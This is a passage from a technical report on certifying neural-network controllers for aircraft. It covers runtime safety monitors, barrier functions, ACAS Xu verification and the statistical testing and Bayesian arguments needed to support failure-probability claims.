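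The networks could steer the aircraft into a collision, and the program usually found an example in under a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program proved safety in about 32 minutes, but only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system.

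Random testing did much worse. Batches of 1.5 million simulations found an average of 17 collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 when the altitude difference changed, so most batches in the second case found none.

Earlier work had proved facts about the networks alone, such as that they command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. These facts don't prove that the aircraft avoid each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft move and what the networks advise a second later. A certifier who receives a proof about a network should ask whether it also covers the aircraft's motion.

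### Barrier functions

A control barrier function assigns each state a number, *B*, that acts as a safety margin. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give the standard conditions. *B* must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. Wherever *B* is zero or more, its rate of change must satisfy

d*B*/d*t* + *α*(*B*) ≥ 0,

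where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it runs out and cannot shrink at all when it reaches zero. The system therefore never crosses into the unsafe states.

For the runway aircraft drifting towards one edge, a suitable function is

*B* = 10 − *y* − *v*² sin *θ* ÷ 2*a*,

where *y* is the offset, *v* the speed, *θ* the heading error and *a* the braking. *B* is the distance in metres that would be left between the aircraft and its limit if it braked now. While it brakes, its offset grows by *v* sin *θ* each second, but the drift still to come shrinks by the same amount. *B* stays constant, so the fallback satisfies the condition. With half the assumed braking, *B* would fall by about 0.5 metres per second at the start of the stop, and the proof would fail at the edge of the recoverable set.

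A monitor can calculate *B* directly and trigger when it drops to 1.4 metres, enough to cover the position error and the drift during the delay. This is better than a fixed offset of 5.1 metres because *B* falls when the aircraft speeds up or turns outwards. The allowance for the delay still has to grow a little with speed and heading error.

### Monitors derived from a verified model

Each of these proofs is about a mathematical model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that renaming a proved model of a bouncing ball "car" does not make any car safer.

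*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) reduces this weakness by checking during operation whether the real system fits the model. Engineers first write the controller and the physics as one program and prove that every run from an allowed starting state stays safe. ModelPlex then derives from that program a formula that compares two successive measured states and is true only if the model permits the change from one to the other. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to a set of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains that this check is enough because the proof also covers the later state if the earlier state met the proof's conditions and the model permits the change.

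On the runway, the model might specify that braking slows the aircraft by at least 3 metres per second every second. If braking starts at 20 metres per second, the speed should be 19.7 or less a tenth of a second later. A reading of 19.85 would mean that the aircraft's behaviour no longer matches the model, which a monitor that only compares the offset with a threshold would not detect. But the fallback is already running by then, and detecting weak brakes would not help the aircraft stop sooner. The check is more useful early in the taxi, when the aircraft has enough room to test its brakes safely.

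A difference of 0.15 metres per second could also be sensor noise. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors give only partial information about their true state. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer apply the same kind of proof to the AI controller, reusing results from control theory to verify neural networks over unlimited time. This approach cannot be used for a neural network that processes camera images, because such a network has no proper specification to verify.

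### Safety without a verified fallback

The theorem requires a fallback that has been proved safe, which is sometimes hard to design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey, reports that some engineers require extensive verification of the fallback, while others make no assumptions about it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use an unverified fallback.

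Their monitor always stores a complete plan that it has already checked, such as "brake until stopped". At each step the AI controller proposes one command, and a second controller, also unverified, extends it into a full plan. The monitor simulates that plan or, if there is uncertainty, computes its reachable states. It accepts the plan only if the system stays safe throughout and would stay safe if it repeated the last command forever. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the new plan is unsafe, late or missing, the monitor carries out the next command from the stored plan. The proof is again by induction, because the first plan is safe and the monitor only replaces it with other safe plans.

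A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one about interference. They call a command recoverable if a safe plan still exists after it. The AI controller always keeps control if it issues only recoverable commands, the second controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

The new architecture was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle, with the ACAS Xu networks as the unverified fallback. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other. The new architecture kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet. That half-foot margin would not protect against a real sensor error, but the required minimum is already 1,000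 feet more than the 500 feet that counts as a near collision.

The monitor now has much more to do. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If a single processor handled fifteen aircraft in turn, checking a one-minute plan would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. A late check is safe because the stored plan continues, but the AI controller would often lose control unnecessarily. The certifier must now also trust the flight model. For the runway aircraft, whose fallback only brakes, verifying the fallback is simpler. The black-box design is more attractive where a safe manoeuvre depends on surrounding traffic.

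### A table behind a collision-avoidance network

The ACAS Xu table needs about 4 gigabytes, which is too much for most aircraft computers. The networks are far smaller, but *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that they gave the table's advice in only about 57 to 70 per cent of the states that call for an avoidance manoeuvre. An average over all states hides this low agreement, because in most states the right advice is to carry on.

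Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks but restored part of the table. They divided the possible inputs into boxes. For each box, verification software computed all the advice a network could give within it and compared that with the advice the table allows there. Where the software could not confirm a match, they stored the table's entries for that box. In flight, a simple check finds which kind of box the current inputs fall in and selects either the network or the table. The check is in effect a monitor whose trigger conditions the engineers have worked out completely in advance.

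The verification covered a restricted case, with both aircraft at the same altitude and fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, divided into 304,000 boxes. A fast tool settled most of them in about 15 minutes, and slower, more exact tools took another two to three days for the rest. The list of failed boxes for the chosen networks takes up about 4 kilobytes, which implies around 170 boxes. The full input space has nearly 37 billion boxes, so checking it at the same pace on the same set of machines would take centuries. The team argues that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, and a certifier would want to see the full argument.

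*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2021 team did not publish enough detail for others to reproduce its results. Christensen and colleagues built a version that anyone can rerun, for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They ran the networks at every point of the table, rather than using verification software, and stored a correction for each wrong answer. The networks were right at 99.65 per cent of points in the horizontal system and 97.77 per cent in the vertical one. The complete horizontal system takes up 4.8 mebibytes and the vertical one 223, almost all of it stored corrections. Real tables would be larger, and for the horizontal system each part would be roughly 10,000 times larger.

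The system matches the table exactly, but only at the table's grid points. In flight, it rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point, so the proof does not show what advice would be best between points. The 2021 box method covers the space between them. Christensen and colleagues argue that their exhaustive check meets several of EASA's learning assurance objectives whatever network the maker uses, because a poor network only makes the stored table bigger.

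That argument works because the table is a complete specification. Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement, and matching it does not prove that the table prevents collisions. Mehmood and colleagues note that nobody had formally proved the original design correct. The runway camera network has no such table. Even with images shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images if each pixel has 256 shades, which is too many to check.

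### Learned certificates checked during operation

Finding a barrier function by hand is hard for complicated systems, so researchers train neural networks to act as barrier functions. A trained function may violate the conditions somewhere in the state space, and checking the whole space can take too long. In a simulated task where one satellite approaches another, Henzinger and colleagues ran an existing verification tool on four such networks. The tool took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers. It had produced no answer after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. It took 6 seconds to find that the largest network, with sixteen layers, was unsafe.

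Their monitor instead checks the function only in the region the satellite could soon reach. If the monitor takes a reading every *ε* seconds and the fallback needs *h* seconds of warning, each check must cover the next 2*ε* + *h* seconds and finish in less than *ε*. The extra 2*ε* covers the time the check takes and the wait until the next verdict. For the runway aircraft, which needs 0.4 seconds to switch and 6.7 to stop, a check with readings every tenth of a second would have to cover the next 7.3 seconds.

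The checks took on average less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available per step. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, so a certifier would need the longest time, not the average. With the largest network, the monitor reported a violation in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A short look-ahead suits a system that can stop quickly, since a faulty function may still be valid in the small region that matters. Henzinger and colleagues warn that if the system is near the edge of the certified region, the fallback may not act in time.

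### Controllers built on foundation models

Some developers now put foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, into vehicles and robots to interpret scenes and plan. Engineers cannot currently verify such a model as a whole. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose letting the model suggest actions while a Simplex-style layer decides whether they reach the machine. Between the model and this layer, they want an explicit description of the scene that lists objects, positions and uncertainties, so that engineers can state and check rules about the scene.

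This is a research agenda and reports no experiment. The theorem applies unchanged because it does not depend on what is inside the AI controller. The difficulty is in the scene description, which depends on learned vision. Engineers can prove that the brakes act early enough for every vehicle in that description, but the proof does not cover a grey van that the vision model misses in fog. Monitors that judge camera images directly might catch some of these errors, but only experiments can show how many.

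Testing can suggest how much uncertainty should trigger the fallback, but Zheng and colleagues say that a threshold set this way is supported by empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. They would let a foundation model draft monitors and safety rules, provided that an independent tool checks each one.

### What the proof leaves out

The theorem assumes that disturbances have fixed limits, while sensor specifications usually give limits that hold for a percentage of the time. Torens and colleagues reproduce an error budget from a standard for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. It lists six position errors of 185, 185, 69, 77, 185 and 145 metres, several of which are limits that hold 95 per cent of the time. The standard combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 367 metres. This is reasonable if the errors are independent and rarely large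 together. A proof that must hold in every case would have to add them, which gives 846 metres, and even that total would not cover readings outside the 95 per cent. A certifier should therefore ask whether the 1 metre in the runway calculation is a true limit or a typical figure.

Errors can still enter after the proof is finished, when someone turns the formula into a program. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the proof to the executable file and use monitors to check the physical assumptions during operation. Torens and colleagues generate the monitor from a specification in RTLola, a formal language whose tools can calculate the monitor's memory use before it runs. They also examine how to trace the generated code back to its requirements, as DO-178C expects.

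| Left out of the proof | How the runway result could fail | Record to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | Water over rubber deposits halves the braking | Brake tests in each permitted condition, with the lowest result set beside the proof's figure |
| Sensor truth | Reflected satellite signals shift the position by 3 metres | Errors measured against surveyed positions, including the largest, and the reason for the limit chosen |
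| Timing | A busy processor delays the monitor by a second | Worst-case timing analysis, and time-stamped traces from sensor reading to brake pressure |
| Hardware | A valve sticks and the brakes do not engage | Failure analysis, results of deliberately injected faults, and the interval between brake checks |
| Code generation | Rounding or a compiler error changes the comparison with the threshold | A verified translation or tests traced to the formula, tied to the exact program installed |

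Only some of these records can make an assumption nearly certain. A verified translation can do this for the code, and timing analysis can do it for a simple processor. Brakes sometimes fail however well the maker designs them. If they fail on one demand in 100,000, the theorem does not apply to that demand, and the maker has to support that failure rate with data.

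## How much testing a probability claim needs

A maker that claims its brakes fail at most once in 100,000 demands needs enough test stops to support that claim. A short calculation shows how many stops that takes, and why no test programme can support a claim of one accident in a billion hours.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose the brakes fail with the same probability *p* at every stop, and no stop affects the next. The chance that *n* stops in a row all succeed is

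(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ.

The probability of seeing no failures in *n* stops falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3 (more exactly 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20). If the true failure probability were higher than 3/*n*, a test of *n* stops would finish without a failure less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability. The brake claim needs 300,000 stops without a failure, which would take about 14 months on a test rig making one stop every two minutes. For 99 per cent confidence, the factor is 4.6 instead of 3. A single failure during the test raises the 95 per cent factor to about 4.7, so the rig would need about 474,000 stops in total, with no second failure.

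Rates per hour work the same way. To support a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the maker needs 3 billion hours without an accident, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft taxiing day and night would take 342 years to accumulate that many hours.

### Attempts to avoid the long test

Two papers from 1993 considered ways around this problem and rejected them. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, first considered direct testing of a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

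They then tried extrapolation, in which developers find a bug, fix it, measure the improvement and project the trend. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six fixes. On the fitted trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 40,000 to 680,000 years.

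Redundancy was the remaining option. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failure were once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably contain no joint failure, and the developers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. In the best-known experiment on this question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers have two undesirable options, which are to accept a less demanding requirement or to give up on confirming the requirement by experiment.

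Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after *t*₀ hours without a failure. The chance of a further *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50 per cent, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000. The 3/*n* bound follows from the same starting assumption, so the two rules are consistent.

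A development method's past successes give only limited support for a claim about its next system. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. They argue that a maker might well build a system that meets the 10⁻⁹ target, but nobody would know until it had been in service for a very long time. They recommend designing the surroundings so that no complex program has to be that reliable.

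### Whether software has a failure rate

Some engineers reject these calculations altogether. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that software fails whenever certain inputs and stored values occur together and otherwise works; it doesn't wear out. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on the next leap day. Just before that failure, the 3/*n* rule would have put its failure rate below one failure per 11,000 hours, with 95 per cent confidence.

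Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this a textbook sampling mistake because the test left out a date on which the program would have to work. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argues that the examples break the conditions of the model they are meant to discredit. A deterministic program can still have a failure probability because the randomness comes from the environment that supplies its inputs.

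The reply is right about the theory, but the leap-day program's testers would have had to know that dates mattered. Nobody has a complete list of what matters for a camera network, so it is much harder to show that a sample is representative.

Statistical testing has worked for less demanding targets. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. According to Littlewood and Strigini's letter, testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the software met this limit. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 3,000 demands.

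### What the safeguard changes

With a safeguard in place, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to the demand rate multiplied by the safeguard's chance of failing on a demand. At one demand per 1,000 hours, the safeguard can fail on at most one demand in a million, so the maker needs about 3 million representative demands without a failure.

The table shows how the work divides between the network and the safeguard. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule to the network.

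| Demands from the network | Allowed failures of the safeguard | Failure-free demands needed | Taxiing hours needed with no demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10 hours | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 30 |
| One per 1,000 hours | 1 in a million | 3 million | 3,000 |
| One per 100,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| One per 10 million hours | 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 million |

If a demand occurs during taxiing trials, the maker only has to count it, and the evidence remains usable. Ten demands in 17,000 hours would also support a rate of one per 1,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence. The middle rows look the most practical. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each taxiing for 2,000 hours a year, would accumulate 300,000 hours in three years.

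Testing 3 million demands takes less than 3 billion hours only if the maker creates them on purpose, for instance by steering a test aircraft badly. The network creates one demand per 1,000 hours, so waiting for 3 million would take the full 3 billion hours. At five minutes a run, one aircraft would need about 28 years for 3 million runs. A hundred simulators, each taking ten seconds a run, would finish in less than four days.

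Artificial demands make testing fast enough, but the maker has to show that they resemble the demands that the network creates in low sun or standing water. A test driver who swerves on a clear morning tests the brakes and the threshold but not the sensors in bad conditions. Repeating that swerve 3 million times adds almost no evidence after the first few thousand runs. The few demands that the network created by itself are the best guide to what the simulator should contain.

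### When one cause defeats both

Suppose that 1 per cent of demands come from a cause that blinds both the network and the safeguard, such as water over the painted line in a design where both rely on cameras. The safeguard fails on all of these demands and on one in a million of the others. The accident rate is

10⁻³ × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The rate is one accident every 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the limit. The common cause accounts for nearly all of it, so the rate would hardly change even if the safeguard never failed on any other demand.

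To keep this contribution below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the shared cause must account for fewer than one demand in a million. A different type of sensor may not help enough. If the monitor uses satellite positions, and the satellite signal is missing 0.1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both channels lack sensor data on 0.01 × 0.001 of demands, or one in 100,000. The accident rate from this cause is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times too high. The maker would need a third source, or a rule that stops the aircraft as soon as the monitor loses its position.

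If a common cause accounts for 1 per cent of demands, a representative test of 300 demands has a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. But if that cause occurs only in bad weather, it will never appear in a test that creates every demand in clear weather, however many runs the maker completes.

Two channels can also fail together when nothing blinds them completely. Suppose a network and a conventional vision program each misread one image in 10,000 in clear weather and one in ten in fog, that 1 per cent of images show fog, and that the two programs' errors are independent within each kind of weather. Both then misread 1 per cent of the images in fog, which is about 100 in a million overall. Each program misreads about 0.11 per cent of all images, so multiplying the two averages gives only about 1.2 joint failures in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 83. Multiplying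 the averages understates joint failures in this way even if the two development teams never met.

In Littlewood and Rushby (2012), *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, the general formula for the chance that both channels fail is

*p*A × *p*B + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B).

Here *θ*A and *θ*B are the chances that channels A and B fail on a particular kind of demand, and the covariance measures how much the same demands are difficult for both. In the fog example, the covariance accounts for almost all of the result. Makers seldom know its value, and measuring it directly would take as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate.

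### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when one of the channels is very simple. Their work was prompted by Sizewell B, whose main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contained no faults. The hard-wired system behind it was so simple that it might plausibly contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it might never fail critically, however long it operates.

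The argument takes three steps. Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one.

1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance of a system failure is therefore no greater than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect, whatever the demand. A failure of A suggests that this demand is difficult, but that has no bearing on whether B contains a fault. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

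In the fog example, the third step doesn't work because both numbers describe what happens on a particular image. If one program fails on an image, the image is probably foggy, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Whether B is imperfect doesn't vary from image to image, but an argument based on imperfection requires the very cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

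A correct proof doesn't guarantee perfection, because the specification may be faulty. Littlewood and Rushby treat a proof as strong evidence of perfection and suggest that the chance of imperfection could credibly be between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

An assessor's opinions about the two channels may still be linked. If A fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the safety requirement, which would count against B too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term, *C*, and assume that the system always fails if any of them is justified. The bound becomes

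*C* + *P*A × *P*B.

With *C* at 10⁻⁵, *P*A at 10⁻³ and *P*B at 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Half of this comes from *C*, the shared doubts, so improving either channel could at most halve the total. British nuclear guidance recommended claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults.

Aircraft need a slightly different version, because the complex channel operates all the time and the simple one monitors it. If the network creates demands at a rate *F* per hour, the accident rate is at most

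*M* + *F* × *P*B,

where *M* is the rate of accidents caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. Take one demand per 1,000 hours and a one-in-10,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect. The second term is then 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the limit. Reducing demands to one per 100,000 hours brings it down to 10⁻⁹, which uses up the whole allowance. The argument therefore doesn't free the maker from collecting evidence about the network, unless it can justify a much stronger claim about the monitor.

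A claim of perfection also covers only part of the safeguard. Brakes can't be perfect. If they are needed once per 1,000 hours and fail on one demand in 100,000, they add 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The trigger threshold can't be perfect either, because whether it leaves enough room to stop depends on the friction that day. Littlewood and Rushby say that the measured condition indicates real danger better on some demands than on others, so engineers have to measure how reliably it does so.

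Assessors who prefer confidence levels can use a related rule by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95 per cent confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that B's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000, can be 85 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than one in 100 million demands. Doubts also add for the bounds in the earlier table, so two bounds that each hold with 95 per cent confidence justify only 90 per cent confidence in their product.

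### False activations

A monitor that halts an aircraft for no reason can also cause an accident. Littlewood and Rushby treat these false activations separately because the low demand rate gives no protection against them. A missed detection matters only when the network makes an error, but a false activation can happen whenever the monitor is running.

The monitor has a second probability of imperfection, which covers only faults that cause false activations. The false-activation rate is this probability times the rate at which a monitor with such a fault would activate, plus a term for shared equipment. The total risk is the missed-detection rate times the loss from a missed detection, plus the false-activation rate times the loss from a false activation.

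For the runway aircraft, suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor has a fault of this kind, and that a faulty monitor would falsely halt the aircraft once every 1,000 hours. The expected rate of false halts is then 10⁻⁶ per hour. If one in 1,000 false halts leads to a collision with a landing aircraft, the accident rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, as much as the limit allows for missed detections. The maker could support the figure of one false halt per 1,000 hours with about 3,000 hours of operation without a false halt, but the chance of a collision depends on the airport.

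This calculation leaves out halts that occur when the software works correctly but receives bad information, such as a reflected satellite signal. Littlewood and Rushby call such activations inappropriate rather than incorrect, and even a perfect monitor would produce them. They advise against a monitor when false activations are dangerous and the available measurements are poor indicators of the hazard.

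### Combining proof, process and testing

The 3/*n* rule uses only the monitor's test results, though a proof and a careful development process should also count as evidence. Bayesian statistics can include them in a prior, which is a set of probabilities that expresses what the assessor believes before seeing the tests. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results. However, a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no assessor has evidence for that much detail.

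In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution, and the simplest case needs only one number.

Suppose the assessor is 95 per cent confident that the monitor's software has no dangerous fault. The other 5 per cent covers every possible faulty monitor. If a faulty monitor fails on a fraction *x* of demands, and the real one has just handled *k* demands without a failure, the chance that it fails on the next is

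0.05 × *x*(1 − *x*)ᵏ ÷ [0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − *x*)ᵏ].

The method uses the value of *x* that makes this as large as possible. A high *x* is unlikely, because the tests would probably have exposed the fault, and a very low *x* does little harm, so the worst value lies in between, close to 1/*k*. The result is about 0.019/*k*. To bring the average chance of failure to one in a million, the maker needs about 19,000 failure-free demands. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs.

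| Confidence beforehand that the monitor has no dangerous fault | Failure-free demands needed for an average failure chance of one in a million |
|---|---|
| No opinion, with every failure probability equally likely | 1 million |
| 50 per cent | 278,000 |
| 90 per cent | 39,000 |
| 95 per cent | 19,000 |
| 99 per cent | 3,700 |

The first row is lower than the 3 million calculated earlier because it is based on the average chance of failure rather than a 95 per cent upper bound.

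The left-hand column comes from proof and process evidence, and the right-hand column comes from testing. Testing exposes faults common enough to appear in 19,000 demands. It cannot raise the worst-case confidence that the monitor has no faults, because any remaining fault could be too rare to appear in the tests. A proof can rule out faults of the kind it covers, however rare they are.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same method for software that runs continuously. They say that if an assessor starts with 95 per cent confidence in the software, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* likely. Under the simple formula, the worst-case chance of those further failure-free hours is 96.4 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for an observer with no prior opinion. They combine this with "bootstrapping". The maker tests for 10,000 hours to justify 100,000 hours in the first year of service, then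 uses that year's record to justify a larger fleet in the next.

Bootstrapping makes the testing feasible, but the claim it supports is much weaker than the usual aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. A 96.4 per cent chance of no failure in the first 100,000 hours leaves a 3.6 per cent chance of at least one, compared with 0.01 per cent at the aviation target. To reach 0.01 per cent with the same amount of testing, the assessor would have to start about 99.986 per cent confident that the software had no faults. The method is more useful for a monitor, which only has to work when the network has already failed.

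### What a failure does to the argument

If the monitor fails even once, it is certainly imperfect, and the assessor can no longer be 95 per cent confident that it is perfect. In the simplest case, the method then guarantees nothing, because the assessor never stated how unreliable an imperfect monitor might be. Salako and Muhammad show that the argument can still hold after a failure if the assessor has also justified some confidence that the monitor is imperfect but very reliable.

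The conservative method requires far more testing than a standard prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely. In one example, the maker wants about 99 per cent confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. The standard prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands, while the conservative method requires between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which beliefs the assessor states. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 for the standard prior and between 52,000 and 63,000 for the conservative method. With some starting beliefs, no number of later successes is enough to reach the required confidence.

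After a failure, makers usually fix the fault and would like to start again with a clean record. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and David Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing.

These calculations also assume that test results are independent. Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence can change the answer considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) even describes cases where the evidence is weak and further successes eventually reduce the confidence a cautious assessor can justify. A long run of successes may mean only that the tests resemble each other and the software is slightly worse than required. This is a realistic worry for a simulator that replays similar swerves.

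### Where the starting confidence comes from

The obvious objection is that the 95 per cent is itself a judgement. In the table, moving from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the required testing by over 35,000 demands, and an applicant can raise the figure without running any tests. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in 1993, using the example of an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 hours. That observer essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

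One reply is to derive the chance that a new system is perfect from how earlier, similar systems have performed, as Strigini, Wright and colleagues do in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*. This replaces opinion with data, but the data are scarce. By the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule, a maker needs 18 earlier monitors, all fault-free, to claim a 95 per cent chance that the next one is too. Each must have been in service long enough to show that it had no dangerous fault. The first monitor built for a learned controller may also differ from its predecessors in ways that make their record less relevant.

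Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 letter suggests another reply, that certifiers already rely on this judgement without writing it down. Daniels and Tudor defend the usual aviation process by citing nearly 30 years of good service under DO-178B and its successor. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is a statistical argument too, and that its supporters should state the probability it implies. Once someone has written down 95 per cent, a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind it or repeat the calculation with 80 per cent.

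The second reply is more persuasive, although stating the judgement openly does not make it correct. A certifier could reasonably ask for results at several starting values and reject a case that works only at the most optimistic one. For a short monitor program with a checked proof, a starting value of 90 per cent may be easy to defend, and a simulator could run 39,000 varied demands.

### Why the network can't use the same argument

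Conservative Bayesian inference helps most when the assessor has good reason to think a component has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI components may not qualify for it, because nobody understands them well enough to have that confidence. The runway network has no chance of being perfect, because its developers have already measured its errors. Salako and Muhammad mention protection functions in autonomous vehicles as a possible use, but their worked examples are about software in general and include no learned component.

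The maker therefore has to estimate the network's demand rate by counting, and retraining interrupts the count. An ordinary software fix may affect a few lines, but retraining can change millions of weights and create errors on images the old network handled correctly. Suppose 50 aircraft each taxi for 100 hours a month and the maker installs a new network every month. Each version accumulates 5,000 hours. Even with no demands, those hours support a rate of about one demand per 1,700 hours. To support one per 100,000 hours, the maker would have to keep the same network in service for five years or show that what it learned about the old version still applies to the new one.

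## How well monitors perform in experiments

A safeguard can contain two kinds of monitor. A limit monitor compares a measured physical quantity with a limit, as the satellite monitor does with the runway aircraft's distance from the centreline. The maker can derive the limit from braking distances and prove that it leaves enough room, so experiments are needed mainly to measure the sensor errors. A trust monitor estimates whether the AI controller is likely to be right about its current input. Nobody can specify which images a network will process incorrectly, so developers usually fit a statistical model to the training data and reject inputs that differ too much from it. Developers can find out how many errors such a monitor catches only by measuring them.

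European regulators want this kind of check. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, call a match between the inputs and the expected distribution "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. Each network in the July 2026 runway report also has a filter for unfamiliar images in front of it. The published experiments on how much protection these filters give are not very encouraging.

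### What to measure

Suppose a network processes 100,000 images (an invented figure) during a taxiing trial, and a trust monitor accepts or rejects each of the network's estimates.

| The network's estimate | Images | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 99,000 | 1,980 | 97,020 |
| Wrong, but harmless | 950 | 870 | 80 |
| Dangerously wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The monitor rejects 900 of the 1,000 wrong estimates, so its missed-detection rate is 10 per cent. However, it catches only 30, or 60 per cent, of the 50 errors large enough to steer the aircraft towards the edge. A certifier needs the second figure, which a maker can get only by counting those errors separately.

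The false-alarm rate is 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2 per cent, which at ten images a second means a false alarm about every five seconds. Designers usually respond by requiring several rejections in a row. Requiring three would reduce false alarms to about one every three and a half hours if they were independent, but they are not, because consecutive images are almost identical and glare that spoils one will usually spoil the next. Waiting for three rejections also adds 0.2 seconds of delay and makes brief errors easier to miss. The maker therefore has to measure delay and false alarms on continuous recordings, because a shuffled set of test images cannot provide either figure. The delay runs from when the estimate becomes dangerous to when the monitor issues its command.

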